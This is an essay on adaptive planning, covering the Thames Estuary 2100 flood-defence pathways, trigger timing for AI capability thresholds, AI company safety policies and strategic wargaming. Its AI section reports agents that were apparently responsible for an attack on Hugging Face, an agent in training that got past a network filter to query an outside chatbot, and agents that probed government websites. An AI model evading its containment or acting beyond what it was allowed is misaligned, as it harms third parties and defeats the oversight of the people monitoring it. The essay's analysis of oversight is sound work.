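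To draw the map, the planners first set measurable targets. They estimate each action's sell-by date across many scenarios, using a model or expert judgement, and drop the actions that don't work. Each remaining action becomes a horizontal line along a time axis and ends at its tipping point. Connecting lines show which other actions could replace it before then. The result looks like a metro map, and every route that reaches the right-hand edge is a pathway that meets the targets throughout. A scorecard beside the map compares the pathways' costs and side effects.

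In the paper's example, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the next century in every scenario. Action B would last only about five more years. Action C would last the century in every scenario except X. If C is much cheaper than A, a planner could start with C and watch for signs of X, as long as switching would still be possible when they appear.

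The map can also show that one decision rules out another. The IJsselmeer is a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for much of the country. Raising its level would store more water for droughts and let the surplus drain by gravity even as the sea rises. If the government kept the present level and bought large pumps to control floods, it would give up the extra water that a higher lake could store. Haasnoot and her co-authors found that the current policy would probably last about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten, so the government had time to consider floods and droughts together. They simplified the case heavily and offer it only as an illustration.

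There is little evidence on whether such plans turn out better than others. Haasnoot and colleagues quote Dewar's own warning that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) cite a complaint that hardly anyone had evaluated how useful pathways are to the people who use them. The methods have still become popular. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how the UN's climate panel has increasingly drawn on them over 25 years.

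### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London that keeps storm tides out of the city. Its engineers expected it to last until 2030. In the early 2000s the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began planning for the rest of the century. It published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012.

The planners could not know how far the sea would rise. Their central figure was 90 centimetres by 2100, and their initial worst case was 4.2 metres, later cut to 2.7. They matched actions to water levels instead of designing a barrier for one of these figures. On one pathway, the Agency raises smaller defences once the sea has risen by 20–30 centimetres. At 60–70 centimetres it turns the barrier's gates further than usual to hold back higher water, and at 80–90 it improves the barrier itself. A rise of 4.2 metres would require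 a barrage, which is always closed. The pathways don't separate until the sea has risen by more than 50 centimetres, so cutting the worst case by 1.5 metres did not change what the Agency should do first.

The planners set a deadline for each decision by estimating when the sea will reach a given level and subtracting the time the work takes. A case study by the German development agency GIZ (2024) puts the lead time for a major change to the Thames defences at 20 to 30 years. The Environment Agency expects the Thames Barrier to stop giving enough protection in about 2070, so someone has to choose its replacement between 2040 and 2050.

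The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports on ten indicators. Five cover the water and the defences: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls, and how often and how reliably the barriers close. The other five cover people and property, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk. The Agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

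The barrier indicator shows how hard it is to set a good trigger. The Agency wants no more than 50 closures a year on average, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. In 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, but no other year up to 2020 had more than 24, and the long-term increase isn't statistically significant. A trigger based on a single year could have set off an expensive building programme after one bad winter. An average avoids this but takes longer to reveal a real change. Brand and Haigh developed a simulation that projects the number of closures from sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges and better forecasting, so the Agency doesn't have to wait for the average to rise.

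The first full update came out in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists these changes:

| Task | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's successor | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have the successor working | by 2070 | by 2070 |
| Planning time for raising the downstream defences | 5 years | 10–15 years |

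The 2021 review had already warned that the upstream work might have to come sooner, because the Agency was now using a higher projection of sea level rise and a higher starting point for ordinary high tides. The other two changes have little to do with the sea. The barrier's successor is still due in 2070, but the Agency now allows ten more years for planning and approval because it learned that it and its partners were slower than it had thought.

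The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the required heights stay the same even when the dates move. The Agency also has yet to choose the Barrier's successor from seven options. The drawback of this flexibility is that the Agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one, in an area where land is in great demand.

The plan was easy to start because London was already very well protected and raising existing walls was a cheap way to buy time. The most expensive decision is still to come. The case therefore shows that an organisation can monitor and revise such a plan for more than a decade, but it does not yet show that the organisation will build a barrier when the trigger is reached.

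### The timing condition

A trigger is useful only if the response is complete before the harm arrives:

detection time + decision time + implementation time < time from the trigger to the harm

One possible signpost for AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says this horizon doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

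Suppose a government believes that AI able to do 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, would be dangerous without new safeguards, and it sets a trigger at 20 hours. If task length doubles every four months, AI will go from 20 to 160 hours in 12 months. But if evaluators need three months to confirm that the trigger has been reached, ministers need four to decide, and companies need nine to install the safeguards, the response takes 16 months. The safeguards are then four months late, and AI can already do 320-hour tasks.

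If the horizon doubles every D months, it takes D × log₂(H/T) months to grow from T hours, where the trigger is set, to H hours, where harm occurs. A response that takes L months is in time only if T is below H/2^(L/D). The table applies this to three growth rates. The first and last come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

| Doubling time | From 20 to 160 hours | Highest trigger that allows 16 months |
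|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025) | 21 months | 33 hours |
| 4 months (recent estimates) | 12 months | 10 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 9 months | 3.6 hours |

The same plan would have worked at the older rate. At the current rate, the government has to respond faster. It can't lower its trigger to 10 hours instead, because METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, was at about 12 hours. Ministers could agree on the decision beforehand, which would cut that step from four months to one, and players in crisis exercises have asked for pre-agreed thresholds of this kind. If companies also prepared the safeguards in advance and cut that step from nine months to five, the whole response would take nine months. That would leave three months to spare if the doubling time is four months, but no time to spare if it is 89 days.

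The 160-hour figure is invented, and a long time horizon isn't the same thing as an ability to do harm. A company might also use a dangerous model internally before anyone outside has tested it, which would use up part of the margin before detection began. But the example shows how little delay the plan can tolerate. The Environment Agency's first update was due in 2022 and came out in April 2023. The monitoring review planned for 2025 was also late; the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) records that a summary of it appeared in August 2026. At the recent rate of 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea hardly rose during these delays, whereas a year's delay in the AI example would use up all three doublings.

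### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI already have policies of this type. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. The test results are the signposts, a defined level of ability is the trigger, and the prepared response is stronger safeguards or a pause. Because a company can test a model before releasing it, the company can in principle detect a dangerous ability before most of the harm occurs.

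Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

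The serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful competitor take the lead, in which case its pause protects nobody. However, companies are most tempted to skimp on safety in a close race, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop in that situation. Somebody also has to judge whether a lead is significant, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. The Environment Agency kept the required heights when it revised its plan and changed only the dates, whereas Anthropic changed what happens once the trigger is reached, which makes it much harder for a government to rely on the policy.

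A company can still pause without having promised to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Without a promise, though, outsiders can't count on a company to pause next time.

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In February 2026 the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it began a limited release. It reserved Astra's full cyber abilities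 for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

This trigger did change OpenAI's behaviour before the company had proof, though it only restricted the release and did not prevent it. The two levels were only about seven months apart, so work on any safeguard against Critical models that took longer than that to build had to start before the first High model appeared.

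OpenAI's training pauses had a different cause. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The harm came before the detection, so the timing condition had failed. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

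The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within five days it announced that it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the company's broadest pause followed misbehaviour, not a score on a capability test. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, which gives outsiders no measurable condition to monitor.

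### Problems with AI triggers, and some remedies

Unlike a tide gauge, an AI test can reach the top of its range as models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so evaluators couldn't have confirmed that a model had reached the hypothetical 20-hour trigger. A planner can choose a trigger within the test's range and have a harder test ready before the old one saturates. A planner can also treat a threshold as crossed once tests can no longer show otherwise, as OpenAI did in August. This will sometimes stop a harmless model, but it also gives companies a reason to pay for better tests.

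People will dispute the readings as well, though some disputes matter less than they seem to. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut delays a trigger by about five weeks. Test conditions can make a much larger difference. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A trigger at 80% would have fired only in the second case. The plan therefore has to specify the test conditions as well as the threshold.

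Secrecy delays a government's detection of warning signs. A company sees its own results first, and a government that hears of them only at release may have no time to respond. Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators should work inside the companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. How much warning this gives a government depends on whether the evaluators are free to report what they find.

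Competitors are the hardest problem, because they may speed up when one company pauses. The Thames planners didn't face this, since pausing building work in London doesn't make the sea rise faster. A shared trigger that bound every leading company to the same response at the same reading would help. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

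A shared trigger would also need a rule for revising it, because the first version will contain mistakes. One option is to let companies tighten a threshold immediately but make them wait six months before a looser one takes effect. This would sometimes leave them with an overly strict threshold during the wait, but it would prevent a company that expected to cross a threshold soon from loosening it first.

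## How a strategic game is built and what it can show

Someone drafting a shared trigger for AI companies can list ways the companies might evade it, but their lawyers will probably find others. In a strategic game, the drafter gives the rule to people playing the companies and watches what they do with it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces modern wargaming to Prussia in the 1820s, where two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for playing out military manoeuvres. The handbook defines a wargame as a model of warfare in which the players' decisions affect events and events affect their decisions. Without the word "warfare", the definition also works for AI policy, and it excludes any exercise whose story would go the same way whatever the players chose.

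### Question, roles and information

Organisers begin with the question the game should answer. In 1966 Francis McHugh, quoted in the handbook, advised them to aim either to give commanders practice in making decisions or to give them information for real ones. Organisers who want to learn how a company could get round the shared trigger need inventive players and perhaps a single afternoon. They need many sessions, half of them without the rule, to test whether companies would obey it more often than a voluntary promise.

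The wording of the question also shapes the answer. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) set out to learn which capabilities participants in RAND's AI crisis exercises wished they had, so their report, *Infinite Potential*, lists missing capabilities. They would have produced a different list if they had asked which existing powers a frightened government might abuse.

The organisers then choose the roles. Anyone they leave out acts only as the organisers decide. A game about the shared trigger with no investor roles would lack the people most likely to press a company to carry on training.

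It also matters who plays the roles. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematics and social science divisions both used Cold War games to study nuclear weapons. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the games, the mathematicians were quick to launch the weapons, while the social scientists held back. Someone who saw only one division's games would have formed a view of nuclear crises that the other division's games contradicted.

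The instructions on a role sheet can matter as much as who plays the role. Researchers writing in War on the Rocks had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The countries avoided war until the researchers told one of them to settle the dispute on its own terms, after which the conflict turned nuclear. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so the result is better treated as a warning than as a firm finding.

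Organisers must also decide who knows what. George Mason University's *Game Instructions* (2018) describes a student game about the Baltic region with five teams: Russia with Belarus, the European Union, NATO, the United States, and the Baltic states with Poland. Each team's interests are secret, and players also have personal goals to hide from their teammates. An alliance can therefore break up for reasons that outsiders can't see. If the organisers of the trigger game let every company see its rivals' test results, nobody could cheat in secret, and the rule would look stronger than it is.

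### Moves and injects

Each round of the Baltic game covers two weeks. Teams use diplomacy, information, military force or economic pressure, and each makes one move per round except Russia, which moves at both the start and the end because of its power and its closeness to the region. Over five rounds, Russia acts ten times and the United States five. Players who conclude that Russia always has the initiative may have drawn that conclusion only from the turn order.

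Games also give players a strong bias towards action that they wouldn't have in real life, as researchers writing in War on the Rocks point out. A government can spend two weeks waiting, but someone who has given up an afternoon to play wants to do something. Listing "wait" among the possible moves might help a little.

An inject is new information the organisers give the players during the game, and its timing can determine what they do. In the exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, participants playing senior American officials first face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They don't learn until the second turn, set about a week later, that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it. If the organisers had revealed the cause at the start, they could not have studied how officials decide before knowing whom to blame.

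### Adjudication and a worked ruling

Adjudication determines the results of the players' moves. In free Kriegsspiel, a style from the later nineteenth century, an umpire hears two opposing plans and uses precedent, experience and judgement to choose the winner, as Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame* explains. Rigid games use formulas or tables instead. In the matrix game, which CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* credits to Chris Engle, players argue over whether a move would work, a referee weighs the arguments, and a dice roll decides the result.

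Suppose the government in the trigger game announces that its inspectors will enter a company's main data centre and confirm that training has stopped. It gives its reasons, and the other players add reasons for or against. *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2019) describes a common rule under which the government then rolls two dice and succeeds if they total 7 or more. Of the 36 equally likely combinations, 21 total at least 7, so the government has a 58% chance of success.

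Each strong argument in favour adds 1 to the roll, and each strong argument against subtracts 1. If the government points out that the company's licence already permits inspections, and the referee judges this argument strong, a roll of 6 is enough. Five more combinations then succeed, so the chance rises to 26/36, or 72%.

| Strong arguments for, minus those against | Roll needed | Winning combinations | Chance of success |
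|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 | 10 | 28% |
| −1 | 8 | 15 | 42% |
| 0 | 7 | 21 | 58% |
| +1 | 6 | 26 | 72% |
| +2 | 5 | 30 | 83% |

These differences compound over several moves. If the government needs three successful moves in a row, its chance is 20% when the arguments for and against each move balance, and 38% when each move has one more strong argument for it than against it. A referee who accepts a point as "strong" three times therefore nearly doubles the chance that the inspections work. Counting the arguments also takes judgement, because Mouat advises that a compelling reason may be worth two points, while two or three weak ones together may be worth only one.

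In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that referees are dominant players, not the impartial controllers people take them for. He thinks their usual methods become unreliable on novel problems, where there is little experience or data to draw on. Transformative AI is an extreme case. A referee in a conventional battle can look up a gun's range, but there is no data on how often companies that promise to stop training actually do so.

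Organisers can share the judgement among the teams. Mouat now prefers to have each team pick a card showing its estimate of the move's chance of success, then combine the estimates and roll percentage dice. This limits the referee's influence, but a minor rule, such as how the estimates are combined, can still change the odds. If five teams choose 30%, 30%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the mean is 54% and the mode, or most common answer, is 30%. Mouat prefers the mode because it is quicker to find, but here it would lower the government's chance of success by 24 percentage points compared with the mean. Teams may also choose a low number because they want the move to fail, a problem Mouat acknowledges.

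Some games leave out chance. Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, defends dice as a way to represent risk and produce a range of results, but concedes that they can distract when the leaders' decisions matter most.

### Debrief and analysis

After play, the participants and organisers discuss what happened and whether it was believable. Edward Parson, who works on environmental policy and negotiation, calls a sober, critical debrief essential in his 1996 chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?". According to *Parson* (2007), a blog post about the chapter by A Horse of Peas, he wants players to have the standing to criticise the design as well as their own choices. If a former executive says that no board would have accepted the pause in round two, that objection may be more informative than the pause itself. Organisers will miss such objections if they spend the last half hour explaining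 the intended lesson.

Analysts then turn the notes into findings, and how they categorize players' actions can change the result. If a company told to stop training only halves it, analysts can count that as compliance or evasion. They should decide which before they know how many companies did it. A Hoover Institution guide to wargames advises collecting enough data to explain why players acted as they did.

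RAND's researchers compiled the issues common to four runs, which is a good way to find widely shared needs. But an idea that only one participant had would rank low in such a summary, even though it might be the one the organisers most needed to hear.

### Four kinds of game

| Type | How it works | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar game | Experts discuss a scenario, make decisions and hear the consequences | Drawing out expert judgement quickly | A senior or talkative person can steer everyone else |
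| Matrix game | Players argue about each move; a referee and usually dice decide | Disputes with many actors and no accepted rules | The referee has to judge the strength of arguments |
| Rule-based game | Fixed rules or tables decide the results | Narrow questions with known mechanisms | The designer must specify the effects in advance |
| Analytic game | Many groups play the same game while the organisers change one feature | Testing whether that feature changes decisions | High cost, and little room for the unexpected |

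The boundaries between types of game are loose. Selway (2025) places the seminar game one step above a BOGSAT ("bunch of guys sitting around talking") because its players make decisions and someone adjudicates the consequences. A game can also change type. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a game about AI development, began as free play with an expert deciding the results. Its organisers later added written rules, which made sessions more consistent and easier to run. The drawback is that the rules may not cover a new kind of treaty that a player invents.

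Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game* describes a large analytic game of the same name, with 580 players in 115 teams. The organisers varied the cyber weaknesses in nuclear command systems to test whether these made a crisis more dangerous. The game had only two moves, no live opponent and no adjudication, so neither a referee nor dice rolls could affect the comparison.

### What players can discover

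The economist Thomas Schelling argued in a 1987 essay that games can produce ideas that careful thought could not, because even rigorous people can't list the things that would never occur to them. He called this an impossibility theorem. Games also motivate people and let an official try a policy without seriously proposing it, he wrote, but these advantages don't explain why games produce such ideas. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) reproduces the passage.

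An opponent with different aims may do one of those things. In an earlier, 1964 defence of gaming, Schelling required at least two separate groups of decision-makers, neither of which knows everything the other is planning. He argued that without this, players can't misread each other, bluff, or wonder what the other side has already done. A Horse of Peas (2007) quotes his comparison with a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it can't judge how hard the face is to find, because they can't stop seeing it.

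The drafter of an AI rule has the same difficulty. Suppose the shared trigger obliges companies to stop "training". The drafter intends the word to cover everything that makes AI more capable, but a player stops the training run and uses the freed chips to run thousands of copies of the existing model as researchers. The drafter can then close the gap or decide that it doesn't matter.

Games don't guarantee such discoveries. Admiral Chester Nimitz said in 1950 that American officers had played out the war with Japan so often that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks, which nobody had imagined.

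A game can also show how a problem is structured. Smith and colleagues cite Parson's view that gaming helps when people don't yet know which factors matter or how they are related. If every company in the trigger game refuses to pause until it knows whether the government will compensate its investors, the drafter has learned that investor compensation belongs in the analysis.

The probability cards expose disagreement in a similar way. Two teams may both support inspections while one gives them a 30% chance of working and the other 80%, a difference they could miss even in a long meeting. Once the teams have shown their cards, the organisers can ask whether they disagree about the technology or about the company's honesty.

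Parson considered four uses of games, and saw most of the value so far in prompting creativity and insight. He also had hopes for games that combine technical and political knowledge of a complex problem, though few people had tried this by 1996. He doubted that games could teach decision-makers the essence of such a problem, because the designer would need to have understood something true and lasting about it that the officials did not already understand better. That standard is hard to meet for AI, since a designer who makes AI advance suddenly in round three will teach officials to expect a sudden advance, whether or not one is coming.

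### What four runs can show

Suppose the organisers run the trigger game four times and no group signs a treaty. It is tempting to report that treaties are unlikely. If the chance of a treaty in any one session is *p*, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

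For four sessions, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Even if treaties occurred in 53% of such games, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that none of the four sessions produced one.

| Sessions without the outcome | How often it could still occur (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | up to 53% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 43 | up to 7% |
| 115 | up to 2.6% |

A unanimous result is equally weak evidence, because if all four groups do the same thing, the true rate could still be as low as 47%. Comparing versions of a game takes even more sessions. For example, four groups might play with the shared trigger and four without it, and three might race ahead in one version but only one in the other. If the rule made no difference and the same four groups would have raced in either version, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the first version 24% of the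 time.

Even the 7% limit after 43 sessions only describes how often treaties would appear if the organisers kept running the same game with similar players. Applying it to governments requires a reason to think that ministers would face a similar situation and respond as the players did. Rubel (2019), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, accepts that games can point to causes and effects, but denies that they can ever truly predict, because so many small accidents influence a war.

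The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent, which is rarely true when the same people design and run them all. Suppose half of all designers write scenarios so hostile that no group ever signs a treaty, and the other half write scenarios in which half the groups sign one. Treaties then occur in a quarter of all games. But someone who runs 43 sessions of a hostile design will see none, and will wrongly calculate that treaties occur in at most 7% of games. Running more sessions of the same design would push that estimate even further below the true rate. Adding a second team of designers would help more, particularly if they disagree with the first team about AI.

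### Experiments or exploration

RAND staff were already arguing about these problems in 1964. In drafts circulated by internal mail, Robert Levine attacked crisis games, and Schelling and William Jones defended them. Levine still found the exchange relevant enough to republish in 1991, according to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). He complained of "ersatz history", meaning scenarios far from the present, and "ersatz people", meaning players who don't resemble the leaders they represent. He also feared that playing through a plausible story makes it feel probable, and that readers will treat anything that sounds like a policy conclusion as confirmed.

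In a more statistical criticism, researchers recently wrote in War on the Rocks that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had too few control sessions and did not adequately test whether their results could be due to chance. Without a control, an organiser who sees companies evade the shared trigger can't tell whether the rule provoked the evasion or the companies would have done the same under any rule.

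Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a crisis game so that they could change important variables and run it again. Parson, however, judged games unsuitable for most experiments, because a complex game is almost impossible to control fully or repeat often. The International Crisis Stability War Game achieved control and repetition by removing the opponent. This allowed a fair comparison, but it also removed the misunderstandings between opponents that Schelling valued most. By his definition it is hardly a game, because no second group makes decisions that the first must guess at.

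Players also know that they won't lose a real election or company in a game, so they may take risks that a real leader would avoid. As early as 1964, Averch and Lavin's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* compared how violence escalates in games and in real crises. Mouat, however, cites research by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong in which role-play predicted decisions in conflicts better than expert opinion or game theory did. This partly answers the charge of "ersatz people", but role-play about transformative AI can't yet be tested in the same way because no conflict over it has run its course.

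People who use games only to generate ideas can accept most of this criticism, since they can check an idea afterwards without a control group. Jones made a similarly modest case for games. He thought they were an imperfect way to decide which weapons to buy, but better than some alternatives, such as preparing to fight the last war again.

A British game from 1905 shows how such checking works. Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing out a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Doubters could check the shortage by counting the available ships, without judging whether Grierson's officers had played the Germans realistically.

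The UK Ministry of Defence goes much further and credits the game with changing the course of British history. It lists the Entente Cordiale with France among the results, but the two countries signed that agreement in 1904, the year before the game.

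## What nuclear war games and pandemic exercises achieved

The Ministry of Defence's mistake about the Entente Cordiale is easy to catch because anyone can look up the treaty's date. The effects of later games are harder to check, since governments classified many of the results and some of the best-known accounts come from people who took part. A game can also be right without changing anything, or change policy without any later event showing whether it was right.

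### SIGMA and the Vietnam War

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the SIGMA games on the growing war in Vietnam. The players included the president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the Air Force, Curtis LeMay. The Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* covers a game from April 1964 in which three teams of about 15 people made two moves, and umpires judged the results without fixed rules.

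In the Vietnam war games, the American team usually planned to bomb North Vietnam until it gave up, and this kept failing. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the games pointed to a long, costly war even when the organisers changed the scenario, rules and players. In 1962, the communist team explained that it meant to win even if that took years, whereas the Americans seemed to be trying not to lose.

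The real war went much the same way. The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates on which the United States began its bombing campaign and landed Marines at Da Nang. The dates are weaker evidence than the games' broader finding, because several players were advising on the real war and may simply have played options they were already considering. But the broader finding depended on the umpires' view of how much damage the North could withstand. LeMay complained that they gave airpower too little weight, and the war didn't fully test his objection, because President Johnson never bombed as heavily as LeMay wanted.

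Two senior officials, CIA director John McCone and George Ball at the State Department, recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air strikes when a recent game had shown that they didn't work. But Bundy and LeMay attacked the games, as did the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who thought they overrated emotion and underrated calculations of damage. The games did not change the policy, and Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results ever got past McNamara to Johnson.

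### Proud Prophet

In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, wanted to know how his country's war plans would hold up in a crisis with the Soviet Union. Thomas Schelling had suggested a game, and he directed the umpires when several hundred people played it. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's most senior officer, secretly made the top American decisions through stand-ins, partly because the other players might have behaved differently if they had known the two men were involved. The Soviet team followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them.

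War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* reconstructs the course of the game. When Soviet forces began to break through in Europe, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with small nuclear artillery shells. American planners had assumed that the Soviets would then accept a ceasefire, but the Soviet team fired back. Both sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other, and each moved on to larger weapons. The game ended in all-out nuclear war and half a billion deaths.

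Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, says that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards abandoned several ideas, including using nuclear weapons early and launching missiles on warning of an attack. This is the best-known claim that a war game changed nuclear policy, but it is hard to check. The Pentagon blacked out the findings in the report it released, so the public account relies mainly on Bracken, Phillip Karber, who helped create the game, and a later newspaper article. NATO's formal doctrine, which allowed it to use nuclear weapons first, stayed in force until 1991. The game may well have changed what Weinberger believed he should do in a crisis, but no public document shows that it changed the plans.

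No event has tested the result either. War Room mentions games in 2004 and 2018 that ended similarly. But the political scientist Reid Pauly studied American games played between 1958 and 1972 and found that senior players were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The Pentagon intended Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game, to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new way of fighting that relied on speed and better information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy forces. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) recounts how he used unconventional methods, including attacks from commercial ships, to defeat an American naval battle group in ten minutes.

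The controllers then restored most of the fleet. Van Riper described this in a secret report, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). A retired naval officer had judged that the attack destroyed or disabled many ships, including major warships. The controllers ruled that it had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship, because they worked backwards from the smallest fleet the Americans needed to continue. A software fault had prevented the American ships from shooting down one kind of missile, but when the naval officer excluded every hit by that kind, he found that only one more ship would have survived.

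Van Riper lists many other restrictions. His forces could not begin major attacks at night. The American side fired 117 interceptors at incoming ballistic missiles, although the Navy expected to own only 50, and not until a year after the scenario was set. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's forces.

Vice Admiral Marty Mayer replied that the organisers had limited the enemy in places so that the experiment could go ahead. That is a fair reason to refloat a fleet, since thousands of troops had come to train and would have learned little by going home on the first day. But a spokesman for the command that ran the exercise then said the exercise had validated the main concepts, which it couldn't do once the controllers had chosen the losses. Van Riper was defending his own side of a quarrel, though he seems careful about it. He rates each restriction by how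 much it would distort the assessment, and he calls several minor.

His report stayed secret until 2024, eleven years after Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, requested it. Jones writes that it foreshadowed the problems American forces met in Iraq from 2003, which is only loosely true. The insurgency did show what lightly armed opponents can do, but Baghdad fell three weeks into the invasion and Iraq never sank an American fleet.

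### Smallpox, Clade X and Event 201

In Dark Winter, a tabletop exercise in June 2001, former officials and politicians responded to a simulated smallpox attack that began in three American states. They had about 12 million doses of vaccine for more than 280 million people and soon ran short. The government later bought enough vaccine for everyone in the country, but nobody can say how much of that purchase was due to the exercise. The government had already placed a smaller order in 2000, and someone mailed letters containing anthrax to senators and journalists three months after the exercise.

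Dark Winter's organisers had assumed that each person with smallpox would infect ten others. Researchers who studied past outbreaks generally estimated between about three and six. Without countermeasures, one case leads to 10,000 new cases in the fourth round of infection if each person infects ten others, but only 256 if each infects four. A vaccine stockpile makes sense in either case, but an official who remembered how fast the outbreak spread in the exercise could badly underestimate what isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts would achieve.

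The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Clade X in May 2018. Its players, again mostly former officials, faced a fictional engineered virus that killed 150 million people because no vaccine was ready in time. The organisers recommended that the United States learn to make vaccines for new diseases within months. In 2020, British regulators authorised a Covid-19 vaccine less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The recommendation was sound and scientists met it, but the research behind the vaccine had begun long before the exercise.

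For Event 201, in October 2019, the centre worked with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Fifteen players from business, government and public health dealt with a fictional new coronavirus that spread from pigs in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The scenario closely resembled Covid-19 but was deadlier. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, less than a quarter as many. The organisers chose the right type of virus, but this did not ensure that their advice was right. They advised countries to keep travel and trade going, whereas New Zealand closed its border and had very few deaths until it had vaccinated most of its people.

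### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Government exercises allow a closer comparison with 2020, because they tested real plans. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes an exercise that involved more than 950 people over three days in October 2016. Ministers and officials held four simulated emergency meetings about an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Public Health England found that British plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic. Some organisations had no plan, or had one so new that nobody had trained with it.

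Play began in the seventh week, when a vaccine was on order and the disease was already widespread. The exercise focused on treating patients and expanding services, and left out the earlier detection and assessment phases. Participants could therefore learn that hospitals would overflow, but had little chance to consider whether testing and contact tracing might have prevented this.

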